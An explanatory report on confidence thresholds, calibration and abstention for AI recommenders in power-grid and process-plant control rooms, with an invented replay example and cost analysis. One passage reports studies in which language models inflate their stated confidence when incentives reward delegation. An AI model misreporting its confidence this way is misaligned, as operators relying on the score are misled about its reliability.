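# Operator-adjustable confidence thresholds for AI recommendations in control rooms

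## What does a confidence threshold do in a control room?

A confidence threshold is a setting on an AI system that recommends actions. The system gives each recommendation a confidence score and displays only those that reach the threshold. An engineer can fix the threshold before the system goes into service, or the organisation can let operators adjust it during a shift, within limits that someone else has approved. This report covers the second arrangement.

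### The operator's job

In a control room, a few people run a large technical system, such as a power grid, a chemical plant or a railway, remotely through screens. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes such screens in a simulator of a formaldehyde plant. The operator has schematic drawings of each section of the plant, graphs of the critical variables, written procedures, and a list showing which of the plant's 80 alarms are active. When the pressure controller on the methanol tank fails, the operator has to notice, find the right procedure and set a nitrogen valve by hand. In the hardest scenario, many alarms go off at once. The supervisor told participants to attend only to the reactor alarm, but none of them kept to that instruction.

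Electricity spreads over a grid's lines according to physics, and each line can carry only so much before it overheats. The grid must also meet the N-1 criterion, which requires it to stay within its limits even if any single line or other element fails. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) describe the remedies available at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*. An operator can open or close a coupler, a switch inside a substation that joins or separates conductors, so that power takes other routes. Or the operator can order power stations to change their output, which is called redispatch and costs more. Switching wears the equipment and carries a small risk of a fault or a human error. But leaving an overload alone can be far worse, because it can set off a chain of failures that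 ends in a blackout, as Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*.

### One recommendation, from data to decision

In an invented example, a grid control room on a winter afternoon receives continuous measurements of line flows and switch positions, along with forecasts of demand and wind. The forecast for six o'clock puts one line at 104 percent of its limit if a neighbouring line fails.

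The *recommender*, the AI system that proposes actions to an operator, finds a possible remedy, which is to open the coupler at a certain substation. A simulation predicts that the line would then be loaded to 91 percent. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes this stage for an assistant built around an AI agent originally trained to control a grid without any human. The assistant checks candidate actions for their effect on the overload and for N-1 security, then presents a set of them to the operator with a projection of what each would do to the live system.

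The *confidence score* is a number that should rise with the chance that the recommendation is sound. A score of 0.84 indicates an 84 percent chance only if the score has good *calibration*, meaning that about 84 in 100 recommendations with that score prove sound.

The software then compares 0.84 with the *threshold*, the lowest score at which it will show a recommendation. The proposal appears if the threshold is 0.80, but at 0.90 it stays hidden and the operator has to find a remedy unaided. Withholding a recommendation in this way is called *abstention*, and the software abstains more often as the threshold rises. Changing the threshold only affects which recommendations the operator sees. It does not improve them, because the data, the model and the proposed actions stay the same.

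In the workflow of *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, the operator must confirm an action before it takes effect on the live grid. Research on automation distinguishes *compliance*, which is acting when the system gives a message, from *reliance*, which is assuming that all is well when it gives none. A confidence threshold affects both because it determines when the system gives a message.

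In pattern recognition, this arrangement is called the "reject option", and its classic analysis is C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow showed that when a machine sorts patterns into classes and the probabilities are known, the best rule is to withhold an answer whenever the probability of the most likely class is below a fixed threshold. Raising the threshold reduces errors but increases rejections.

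The formaldehyde simulator contains a related gate. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) combine two models. The first, a probabilistic model of the plant built from expert knowledge and physical equations, gives an interval for a control setting. The second, an agent trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), gives one exact value. If the exact value lies inside the interval, the operator sees it. Otherwise, the operator sees only the procedure and the interval. Abbas and colleagues call this a confidence threshold, but it tests whether the two models agree and has no adjustable cutoff for a confidence score. It also withholds less than the gate in the grid example, because the operator still gets a rough answer.

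### How the threshold differs from an alarm limit

A confidence threshold applies to a score that the AI system gives its own recommendation, whereas a process alarm limit applies to a measured quantity, such as the pressure in a tank, and needs no AI system. The two are easy to confuse because control rooms already have many limits. The confidence score does not measure the condition of the plant, so it can be high when the plant is in serious trouble or low when the plant is running normally.

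Raising the limit on a high-pressure alarm and raising a confidence threshold both reduce the number of messages an operator receives, but they have different effects. With a higher alarm limit, the operator gets fewer alarms because the pressure can climb further before one sounds, which allows more danger in the plant. A higher confidence threshold reduces the number of recommendations by filtering out those the AI is less sure of.

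The absence of a recommendation also means something different from the absence of an alarm. If the instruments work, the absence of a high-pressure alarm means that the pressure is below its limit. An empty recommendation panel can mean that nothing needs doing, or that a line is heading for 104 percent loading and the best available remedy scored 0.84 against a threshold of 0.90. In the invented control room, the alarms have their own management rules and stay on whatever the threshold, so the operator still learns of the overload but doesn't see the proposed remedy.

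Some designers instead use low confidence to trigger an alert. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite a framework by Antoine Marot and others for assisting grid operators, which sends the operator an alarm in advance when confidence in the agent's action is low. The aim is to keep the operator in the loop.

### The running example

The figures for the invented control room are also invented, and they are round so that the arithmetic is easy to follow. Before the recommender goes into service, engineers run it on a *replay set* of 2,000 past situations. A replay set is a collection of past or simulated situations on which engineers score and check recommendations before anyone approves a threshold. For each situation, the recommender proposes one action and gives one score. A full network simulation then computes what would have happened if the operator had carried out the action.

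In 200 of the 2,000 situations, the recommended action would have breached an operating limit. These 200 recommendations are *unsafe*, and the other 1,800 are *sound*. A sound recommendation breaches no limit, but it is not necessarily the best or cheapest action.

That count depends on how thorough the simulation is. Grid planners often use the DC approximation, a simplified calculation that is fast enough to screen many network configurations. Groeneveld and colleagues warn that a result below 100 percent in this calculation shows only that no line overheats in the contingencies studied, not that voltages, stability and protection systems are in order. The example assumes a check that covers all of these. With the DC approximation alone, some of the 200 might have passed as sound.

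Two fractions describe what happens at any given setting of the threshold:

- *Coverage* is the number of recommendations shown, divided by 2,000.
- The *unsafe share* is the number of unsafe recommendations shown, divided by the number of all recommendations shown. The technical literature calls this kind of quantity selective risk.

With the threshold at zero, every recommendation appears, so coverage is 100 percent and the unsafe share is 200 in 2,000, or 10 percent. As the threshold rises, coverage falls or stays the same. Raising the threshold is meant to reduce the unsafe share too, which requires unsafe recommendations to generally score lower than sound ones. It will also hide some sound recommendations, called *suppressed recommendations*, that would have helped the operator.

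The 10 percent is not an accident rate, because operators may recognise an unsafe proposal and refuse it. A replay of old situations cannot show how often they would.

Operators in this control room may adjust the threshold only within a *permitted range* (also called the governed range), a set of settings that the organisation has approved beforehand. The range can differ between *operating modes*, which are named network conditions such as normal, storm or restoration after a blackout.

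### AI advisers in control rooms, 2025 and 2026

AI advice is still rare in working control rooms. The best-documented case in the power sector is GridOptions, which TenneT's operators use to plan for congestion, when there is more power than the lines can safely carry. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe the first version in *GridOptions Tool*. It covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations, in an area where new solar parks have changed the pattern of flows. Each strategy the tool offers specifies the network configuration for every hour of the following day. Engineers work out strategies offline from many historical days, evaluate new ones with the operators, and update the resulting shortlist perhaps once a month. The tool then tests the shortlist against the forecast for each new business day. Computing new strategies every day would have kept operators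 waiting too long and given them too many unfamiliar plans to absorb.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent, though they leave a detailed analysis over many congested days to a separate article. The display marks hours in yellow or red when values such as line loading exceed warning thresholds. These warnings concern the predicted state of the grid and the strategy, not the reliability of the tool's output, for which there is no confidence score. Operators compare the shortlisted strategies and choose one, which is an alternative to withholding recommendations that fall below a confidence threshold.

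In 2025, Leyli-abadi and colleagues, including Jan Viebahn of TenneT, described GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room and said it was in current use. They also listed uncertainty quantification among the things it still needs. A confidence threshold cannot work without some measure of uncertainty. In more recent TenneT research, the method of Groeneveld and colleagues finds the complete set of best trade-offs for a highly congested day in under three minutes, once the preparatory calculations are done, but it also leaves out uncertainty, treating the forecasts of supply and demand as certain.

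NESO, the system operator for Great Britain, finds trials of network topology optimisation promising, but says that current solutions are still used only in test environments or for limited control-room support.

The formaldehyde studies are simulator experiments whose participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. Amazu and colleagues had 92 people work with four set-ups, ranging from paper procedures with unsorted alarms to on-screen procedures with AI suggestions. Each person had an hour of training and an hour of scenarios. Abbas and colleagues compared set-ups with and without the AI in 47 participants. With the AI, participants performed better and had a lower workload, but they showed signs of over-reliance and reduced situational awareness. Many of Amazu and colleagues' participants, however, preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI's suggestions, and some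 turned to the AI only when time was short. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) uses data from the four set-ups to look for behaviour that predicts a correct alarm response.

In July, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) in the United States announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS) to develop and evaluate AI tools for grid operators. The tools are meant to help operators make decisions during fast-moving disruptions, such as which lines to shut off during a wildfire. They will be tested in the laboratory's operations centre, which PNNL says has two control rooms that mirror real grid operations. The trial is at an early stage, and the announcement contains no results. Separately, AWS (2026) has presented slides on an AI "Co-Operator" that would set out risks, consequences and options for a human, who would make the decision.

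None of these accounts describes a confidence threshold that operators can adjust. The closest is the gate in the formaldehyde simulator, but the plant model determines its position. Evidence about adjustable thresholds therefore has to come mostly from medicine and online experiments, and each result has to be checked separately for whether it would hold in a control room with 80 alarms.

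## What must a confidence score measure?

The coupler recommendation from the winter afternoon has a score of 0.84. Before anyone sets a threshold on that score, engineers have to decide which probability it represents. It could be the probability that an expert would agree with the recommendation, that the action would remove the overload, or that the action would be safe. These probabilities can differ widely for the same recommendation.

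### Agreement, effect and safety

If a recommender is trained on records of past decisions, its score tends to estimate the chance that an experienced operator would choose the same action, because the model learns to give high probability to whatever operators usually did. A score could instead estimate the chance that the action works, meaning that it brings the line back under its limit. In the running example, the score is meant to estimate the chance that the recommendation is sound, meaning that the action breaches no operating limit anywhere on the network.

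An action can have high expert agreement and high effectiveness and still be unsafe. Nineteen out of twenty operators might open the coupler, and the line might drop to 91 percent of its limit as predicted, while the voltage at a substation further along falls below its minimum. An order that takes a line from 97 to 96 percent of its limit, on the other hand, can be safe but achieve almost nothing.

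Suppose engineers sort the 2,000 replayed recommendations by expert agreement and show only the top half. If unsafe actions are as common among familiar moves as among unusual ones, 100 of the 1,000 shown are unsafe, the same 10 percent as before filtering. The advice becomes more conventional without becoming safer. The unsafe share could rise if operators formed their habits on an earlier version of the network.

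The same caution applies to published accuracy figures. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) tested a confidence threshold on software that sorted 10,000 hospital cases into care pathways. At a threshold of 0.95, the software handled about 1 percent of the cases and assigned the correct pathway in 98.6 percent of those. That figure does not measure how many patients came to no harm.

Even a score that estimates safety cannot replace a check on hard limits. The score describes how often similarly scored recommendations prove sound, whereas a hard limit applies to the one action the operator is about to take. Two recommendations in the replay set scored 0.95 or more and were still unsafe. A simulation of each proposed action, run before display, could block any action that breaches a limit in the forecast, and it should do so regardless of the score or the operator's threshold. The score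 would then cover what the simulation misses, such as problems caused by a wrong forecast or out-of-date network data. The counts in the example exclude this check, so they show what the score can do alone.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes software that uses a similar division of labour to verify scientific claims. The software splits a claim into conditions, marks some as critical, and compares each with the evidence. If the evidence contradicts one critical condition, the software rejects the claim, however well the evidence supports the rest. It then applies the confidence threshold, which only determines whether the user gets the verdict. This is an analogy from text analysis, not a test on a power grid, but it shows how a design can keep a veto separate from a score.

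### Ranking and calibration

A good score gives sound recommendations higher numbers than unsafe ones. The usual measure of this *ranking* is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sound recommendation scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores.

Calibration concerns the numbers themselves and not just their order. The most common measure of it is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Engineers sort the *N* recommendations into bands by score and compute

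$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,a_b - c_b\,\right|$$

where *n_b* is the number of recommendations in band *b*, *a_b* is the share of them that are sound, and *c_b* is their average score. The ECE is therefore the average gap between score and observed frequency, with larger bands counting for more. In the invented control room, the replay gives these results:

| Score | Average score | Cases | Unsafe | Sound share |
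|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 0.600 | 400 | 136 | 66.0% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.750 | 300 | 38 | 87.3% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.825 | 200 | 10 | 95.0% |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.875 | 200 | 7 | 96.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.925 | 400 | 7 | 98.3% |
| 0.95 and above | 0.975 | 500 | 2 | 99.6% |

The scores rank recommendations fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.85 when two recommendations in the same band count as a tie. The ECE is about 0.07, and the average score is lower than the share of sound recommendations in every band. The coupler recommendation, at 0.84, is in a band where 95 percent of cases are sound. An operator who reads 0.84 as a probability would expect a breach about one time in six, but the rate in the replay was one in twenty.

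Engineers can correct this by relabelling the scale, so that the display shows 0.95 where the raw score is 0.84. This makes the setting easier to understand. But if the relabelling preserves the order of the scores, it doesn't change which recommendations a threshold can separate, so it cannot fix a poor ranking. A cutoff at the old 0.80 and one at its new equivalent let through the same 1,300 recommendations.

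A score can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. If the recommender gave all 2,000 recommendations a score of 0.90, the ECE would be zero, since 90 percent of them are sound, but every threshold would show either all of them or none.

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) found a milder version of this problem in practice, where the score with the better ECE made the worse gate. They compared several ways of scoring a small language model's answers to questions, most of which had the answer in an accompanying passage. When the model rated its own answers, the ECE was only 0.07, but the ranking was close to random. A small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal state had an ECE of 0.22 and an AUROC of about 0.88. With a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier let through 76 percent of the correct answers, and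 95 percent of all the answers it let through were correct. At the same cutoff, the self-ratings let through nearly every answer, and 82 percent of those were correct, compared with 80 percent with no gate.

The self-ratings also took only 8 distinct values across 10,705 answers. An operator setting a threshold on such a score could move the slider some way without any effect, then lose a large block of recommendations at the next step. Alves and Vermeersch, who work for a company, tested a single model with 2 billion parameters, and the classifier transferred only modestly to other question sets. Their results are better evidence that ECE can mislead than that the classifier would work elsewhere.

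### When a higher threshold lowers the unsafe share

Raising a threshold can never increase the number of unsafe recommendations on display, but it can increase their share if it removes a larger fraction of the sound recommendations than of the unsafe ones. Doku gives the exact condition under which accuracy never falls as the threshold rises: for any two thresholds, the recommendations that score between them must be no more accurate, on average, than those that score above the higher one. If a pair fails this condition, raising the threshold from the lower value to the higher one reduces accuracy. Doku calls the stretch of scores between them an *inversion zone*.

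Raising the threshold improves accuracy only if the recommendations it removes are less accurate than those it keeps, because the accuracy at the lower threshold is a weighted average of the two groups' accuracies. In the replay, moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removes a group in which 95 percent of recommendations are sound and leaves 1,100 recommendations, of which 98.5 percent are sound, so the unsafe share falls from 2.0 to 1.5 percent. The sound share rises from each band to the next, so the condition holds at all the band edges in the table.

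Suppose that 40 of the 500 recommendations in the top band were unsafe instead of 2. At a threshold of 0.90, the display would show 900 recommendations, 47 of them (5.2 percent) unsafe. A cautious operator who raised the threshold to 0.95 would increase the unsafe share to 8 percent.

Doku also gives a stricter condition, that expected accuracy never falls as the score rises. Meeting it guarantees the condition on slices but isn't necessary for it. Doku admits that the mathematics is simple and says its value lies in the test it suggests, which is to sort held-out cases into bands before using a threshold and look for inversions, where a higher band does worse than a lower one. The hospital data had none, with accuracy rising from 23 to 36, 65, 86 and 94 percent across five bands of increasing confidence. But in advertising data sorted by a hand-tuned score, 9.3 percent of browsing sessions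 in the low band led to a conversion, such as a purchase, compared with only 6.9 percent in the middle band. A model fitted to the same inputs removed the inversion, so the problem was the hand-tuned score.

The test's failure was harder to fix on film ratings, where Doku trained software on older ratings and tested it on newer ones. The score was based on how many earlier ratings the software had for the viewer and the film. Withholding the least certain 10 percent of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but withholding 25 percent raised it to 1.035, worse than withholding nothing. Having many old ratings did not make predictions more accurate when tastes had changed. Adjusting the threshold to recent data didn't help either, because the score ranked the predictions wrongly. This is the paper's main evidence of failure, but it comes from one dataset, and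 all of Doku's tests were offline. An approved range could have the same problem if the network has changed since the replay.

### Where scores come from

Many AI systems choose from a fixed list of options and give each a probability, so the probability of the chosen option can serve as its confidence score. These probabilities are often too extreme. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, had to divide the raw outputs of GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, by 4.1 before the probabilities roughly matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. When a language model writes free text, the score also depends on which words it covers. Alves and Vermeersch got an AUROC of 0.80 by averaging over the words of the answer, but only 0.64 by averaging over the whole output, including the formatting.

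An *ensemble* consists of several models trained separately on the same task, and the score falls as their answers diverge. On the film ratings, Doku trained five models that differed only in their random starting points. Withholding the 25 percent of predictions with the most disagreement reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001. This was much better than the result from counting past ratings, but one small inversion remained. Models trained on the same data can also be wrong together. Five grid models trained without examples of a particular type of substation fault may agree on a bad action.

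For a control room, simulation is the most natural source of a confidence score. Engineers could run the proposed action through 100 variations of the forecast and use the share of runs without a breach as the score. This estimates safety directly, but only within the simulation. If the forecasts vary too little, nearly every action scores close to 1. A simulation that uses the DC approximation checks line loading but not voltage. If the recommender also searches for its actions in the same simulator, the search will favour actions that look good because of the simulator's errors, so it would be better to score them with a separate model of the network.

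How a system combines several checks into one confidence score also matters. Abdaljalil and colleagues subtract the evidence against each critical condition from the evidence for it, and use the largest absolute difference as the score. One clear condition is therefore enough for a high score, even if evidence on the others is missing. For a switching action, the smallest safety margin would be a better basis for the score, since a single breached limit makes the action unsafe.

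Developers can also ask a language model how confident it is, which works even when the supplier provides only the model's text output. But the answer may not measure correctness well. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then asked them in a separate step whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. In four models that answer without extended reasoning, the ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. The ratings distinguished correct from incorrect answers with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for calibrated answer probabilities. On one test, one model gave a rating of 100 to over 98 percent of its answers. In four reasoning models, the ratings also predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness.

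Incentives can distort the number further. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) put a language model in a game where it earned a fee whenever a user delegated a task to it. They gave the model its true probability of success, but it still reported high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found systematic inflation when reported confidence affected which agent got a task. A grid recommender earns no fees, but retraining it to maximise how many recommendations operators accept would create a similar incentive, because operators can't accept a recommendation that falls below the threshold.

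### Should the language model know the threshold?

If the recommender is a language model, ordinary software can compare the score with the threshold after the model has finished, or the developer can write the threshold into the model's instructions and let the model determine whether to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the second approach for tests of language models, not for control rooms, on the grounds that test-takers who know the penalty for a wrong answer can judge when a guess is worthwhile.

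Kumaran and colleagues tested the instructed version on 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. They told GPT-4o to judge its confidence silently, answer only if that confidence was above a stated threshold, and otherwise choose a fifth option, to abstain. They varied the threshold from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. As the threshold rose, the model abstained more, and the accuracy of its remaining answers increased by about one percentage point per step.

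However, GPT-4o abstained more often than the stated threshold called for. On questions where its calibrated confidence was 80 percent, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of about 46 percent. Other models deviated in different ways. Gemma 3 hardly abstained under the instructions written for GPT-4o, and the researchers tried 20 rewordings to find one that worked well. An operator who set such a system to 80 percent would have little idea how confident the model had to be before it made a recommendation.

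The instruction also changed the confidence that the researchers measured. They calculated confidence from the probabilities of the four answers, both in an earlier run without a threshold and in the run with one. With the earlier measurement, abstention correlated about equally strongly with confidence (−0.69) and with the threshold (0.63). With the later one, the correlation was −0.91 with confidence and only 0.11 with the threshold. The later confidence already reflected the threshold. Some of this may result from how confidence was measured, because abstention was a fifth option that took a share of the total probability. These were also internal probabilities, as the researchers collected verbal ratings only in the earlier run. Either way, the later number is a problem as a score because it changes with the threshold it is supposed to be compared with.

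In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got a different result when they told models the penalty for a wrong answer instead of a threshold. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstention scores 0, a model should answer only when its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), or about 0.91 for a penalty of 10. Varying the penalty from 0.1 to 100 barely changed the models' stated confidence or how often they abstained. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because working out a threshold from a penalty is harder than following a stated one, and the models and questions also differed. But the instruction didn't work as a precise control in either experiment.

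Wang and colleagues then moved the gate outside the models, applying the formula to each model's stated confidence. On a very difficult set of questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the score of all ten models. GPT-5-mini, for example, went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Yet all ten scores remained below zero, the score a model would get by never answering, because the gate applied the threshold correctly but the stated confidence was far too high.

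The case for an external gate is therefore strong, but it concerns control over the threshold, not the quality of the score. An external gate also makes the replay much more useful, because if the threshold doesn't influence the model, engineers can score the 2,000 situations once and calculate the results for every possible setting. Putting the threshold in the instructions may change the scores and even the recommendations, so each setting would need its own replay. These experiments used quiz and exam questions, and nobody has shown how large the effect would be for switching actions. A control room can avoid the issue by keeping the current threshold out of everything the model receives, including any later training data that records which recommendations passed.

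## What is gained and lost when the threshold moves?

In the replay, a threshold of 0.80 hides 174 of the 200 unsafe recommendations from the operator, along with 526 of the 1,800 sound ones. A threshold of 0.95 hides 198 of the unsafe ones and 1,302 of the sound ones. To choose between such settings, an organisation has to count how many recommendations of each kind every increase removes, and judge how harmful it is to show an unsafe one or hide a sound one.

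### The risk-coverage curve

Let *S(t)* be the number of sound recommendations that score at least *t*, and *U(t)* the number of unsafe ones. Then

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{S(t)+U(t)}{2000}, \qquad \text{unsafe share}(t) = \frac{U(t)}{S(t)+U(t)}$$

Adding up the score bands from the top gives both quantities for each setting:

| Threshold | Shown | Unsafe shown | Sound suppressed | Coverage | Unsafe share |
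|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 200 | 0 | 100% | 10.0% |
| 0.70 | 1,600 | 64 | 264 | 80% | 4.0% |
| 0.80 | 1,300 | 26 | 526 | 65% | 2.0% |
| 0.85 | 1,100 | 16 | 716 | 55% | 1.5% |
| 0.90 | 900 | 9 | 909 | 45% | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 2 | 1,302 | 25% | 0.4% |

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the term *risk-coverage curve* for a plot of the error share against coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to software that identifies molecules, compares this curve with the one that random rejection would produce, a flat line at the overall error rate. On the grid, random withholding would leave about 130 unsafe recommendations among 1,300 shown, whereas withholding by score leaves 26.

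Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. This helps when comparing two recommenders, but a control room uses only a small part of the curve, and the recommender with the smaller overall area can perform worse in that part.

Moving the slider by the same amount can also have very different effects depending on where it starts. In Doku's hospital data, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 cut coverage from 84 to 23 percent, while accuracy rose from 39 to 64 percent. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 cut coverage from 8 to 3 percent, while accuracy rose from 86 to 93 percent.

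### The price of each step

Moving the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 hides another 300 recommendations, of which 38 are unsafe and 262 are sound. That is 6.9 sound recommendations lost for each unsafe one stopped (262/38). The ratio is 19.0 for the step to 0.85 (190/10), 27.6 for the step to 0.90 (193/7), and 56.1 for the step to 0.95 (393/7).

In the last step, operators lose 393 sound recommendations to avoid seeing seven unsafe ones. The safety gain sounds larger when it is described as a fall in the unsafe share from 1.0 to 0.4 percent.

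Raising the threshold hides more and more sound recommendations for each unsafe one, for a general reason that Chow worked out in 1970. As *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains, the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold, so early rejections remove more errors than later ones. If the score is calibrated, recommendations just above a threshold *t* are sound with probability *t*. Hiding them loses *t*/(1 − *t*) sound recommendations for each unsafe one, which is 9 at a threshold of 0.90, 19 at 0.95 and 99 at 0.99. The ratios in the replay are higher than the raw scores suggest because those scores understate how often recommendations are sound. In the band from 0.85 to 0.90, the average score of 0.875 implies a ratio of 7, but the true ratio is 27.6.

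### Chow's rule

Whether 27.6 is too much depends on the cost of each mistake. Let suppressing a sound recommendation cost 1 unit, and let showing an unsafe one cost *C* units. Suppose for now that showing a sound recommendation and hiding an unsafe one cost nothing. If a recommendation has probability *p* of being sound, showing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and hiding it has an expected cost of *p*. Showing it is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

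$$(1-p)\,C \le p, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p \ge \frac{C}{C+1}$$

This is Chow's rule, written for the grid example. Textbooks usually state it with a fixed penalty *c* for every rejection and a penalty of 1 for every error, which gives a cutoff of 1 − *c*. The two forms agree when *c* = 1/(*C* + 1). The worked example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets *c* to 0.2, equivalent to a *C* of 4, so the system answers when the probability is above 0.8. The paper also notes that the rule depends only on which side of the cutoff a probability is on. A control room therefore needs accurate calibration near the cutoff but can tolerate confusion between 0.99 and 0.999 when the cutoff is well below both.

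With a *C* of 10, the cutoff is 10/11, or 90.9 percent. In the replay, 87.3 percent of recommendations scoring between 0.70 and 0.80 are sound, which is below the cutoff, but the next band reaches 95.0 percent, so the threshold is 0.80. A *C* of 25 raises the cutoff to 96.2 percent. The band from 0.85 to 0.90 just meets it at 96.5 percent, so the threshold is 0.85. A *C* of 50 raises the cutoff to 98.0 percent and the threshold to 0.90, because 98.3 percent of recommendations in the band above are sound. Comparing *C* with each band's ratio of sound to unsound recommendations gives the same thresholds, because raising the threshold past a band is worthwhile only while that ratio is below *C*.

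The total cost at each setting is *C* times the number of unsafe recommendations shown, plus the number of sound ones suppressed:

| Threshold | *C* = 10 | *C* = 25 | *C* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (show everything) | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.70 | 904 | 1,864 | 3,464 |
| 0.80 | **786** | 1,176 | 1,826 |
| 0.85 | 876 | **1,116** | 1,516 |
| 0.90 | 999 | 1,134 | **1,359** |
| 0.95 | 1,322 | 1,352 | 1,402 |
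| Show nothing | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

Even at a *C* of 10, showing every recommendation costs more than having no recommender. Near the best setting, though, the total cost changes slowly. With a *C* of 25, choosing 0.90 instead of 0.85 adds less than 2 percent to the cost, while 0.70 adds two thirds. An organisation that can only estimate *C* at around 25 can still rule out the low settings.

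The cutoff applies to the probability that a recommendation is sound, so entering it as a raw score can give the wrong setting. An engineer who calculated 0.909 for a *C* of 10 and set the slider near 0.90 would incur a loss of 999 units instead of 786. If the scores were overconfident, the same mistake would let through too many unsafe recommendations.

Cremer and Strbac (2019), in *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment*, found that calibration matters in a related problem, predicting whether the grid would stay secure after a particular fault. Their software declares the grid secure only when its confidence exceeds a threshold derived from the costs of missed and false alarms. On a small test network, this threshold reduced risk when applied to calibrated probabilities but left risk high when applied to uncalibrated scores, especially when missed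 alarms were much more expensive than false ones.

### Setting a cap instead of a cost

Many organisations would struggle to put a number on *C*. For this reason, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) offers the alternative of fixing the highest acceptable error share and then maximising coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both this approach and the reverse, which is to fix a minimum coverage and then minimise the error share. Among the settings in the table, a 2 percent cap on the unsafe share selects a threshold of 0.80, and a minimum coverage of 50 percent selects 0.85.

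A cap still implies a judgement about how many sound recommendations are worth giving up to stop one unsafe one. A 1 percent cap selects 0.90, which is the best setting in the table only if *C* is between 27.6 and 56.1. If the managers who approve the cap would not give up 28 sound recommendations, the cap is too strict for their own preferences.

A threshold should be judged by the risk of the recommendations just above it, not by the average risk of all those that pass. With a *C* of 20, Chow's rule allows each recommendation at most a 4.8 percent chance of being unsafe. At a threshold of 0.70, 4.0 percent of the recommendations that pass are unsafe, but that average includes the very safe ones at the top. Between 0.70 and 0.80, nearly 13 percent are unsafe. The correct setting is 0.85.

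Giving abstention no penalty causes a different problem. Abdaljalil and colleagues do this in their work on scientific claims, where a reader can wait for better evidence. If only errors are penalized, the policy with the lowest penalty is to answer only when certain, so their method also needs a constraint on coverage. A grid operator with an overload forecast for six o'clock cannot wait indefinitely, and has to pay for some other remedy when the system abstains.

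### What goes into *C*

The numerator is an expected cost, so it depends on how often an unsafe recommendation leads to harm. Suppose that carrying out an unsafe recommendation costs €500,000 on average and that operators carry out one in ten of those they see. Showing one then has an expected cost of €50,000. If missing a sound recommendation adds an average of €2,000 to redispatch costs, *C* is 25. If operators carried out one in five unsafe recommendations instead, *C* would be 50 and the best threshold would move from 0.85 to 0.90, even though the recommender had not changed.

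Using the cost of a blackout without its probability would make *C* far too large. Cremer and Strbac assumed that a missed alarm costs between 500 and 10,000 times as much as a false one. Using even the lower ratio directly in Chow's rule would require 99.8 percent of recommendations to be sound. The best band in the replay reaches only 99.6 percent, so the recommender would never show anything. But Cremer and Strbac's formula also includes the probability of the fault. For a fault with a probability of 1 in 10,000, a cost ratio of 10,000 gives a threshold of only about 0.5. Similarly, a recommended action that breaches the N-1 criterion does its damage only if another element fails during the breach.

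Their ratios were also assumed, drawn at random from four values rather than estimated from real outages. When they tested wrong estimates on French grid data, a hundredfold error for a single fault did little harm, but a tenfold error in the same direction for all eleven faults could increase the remaining risk considerably. For a control room, this suggests that a consistent bias in estimating *C* is more dangerous than a single bad estimate.

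*C* also differs between actions. *Assured autonomy* (2025) lists fallbacks for a grid that range from conservative redispatch to automated protection and, as a last resort, controlled load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to keep power on for the rest. An unnecessary redispatch order mostly wastes money, while an unnecessary load-shedding order leaves people without power. But higher stakes do not always mean a higher threshold, because *C* is a ratio. When load shedding is the only way to prevent a blackout, suppressing a sound recommendation also does great harm. If the losses from an unnecessary order and from a suppressed sound one both increase tenfold, the best threshold stays the same.

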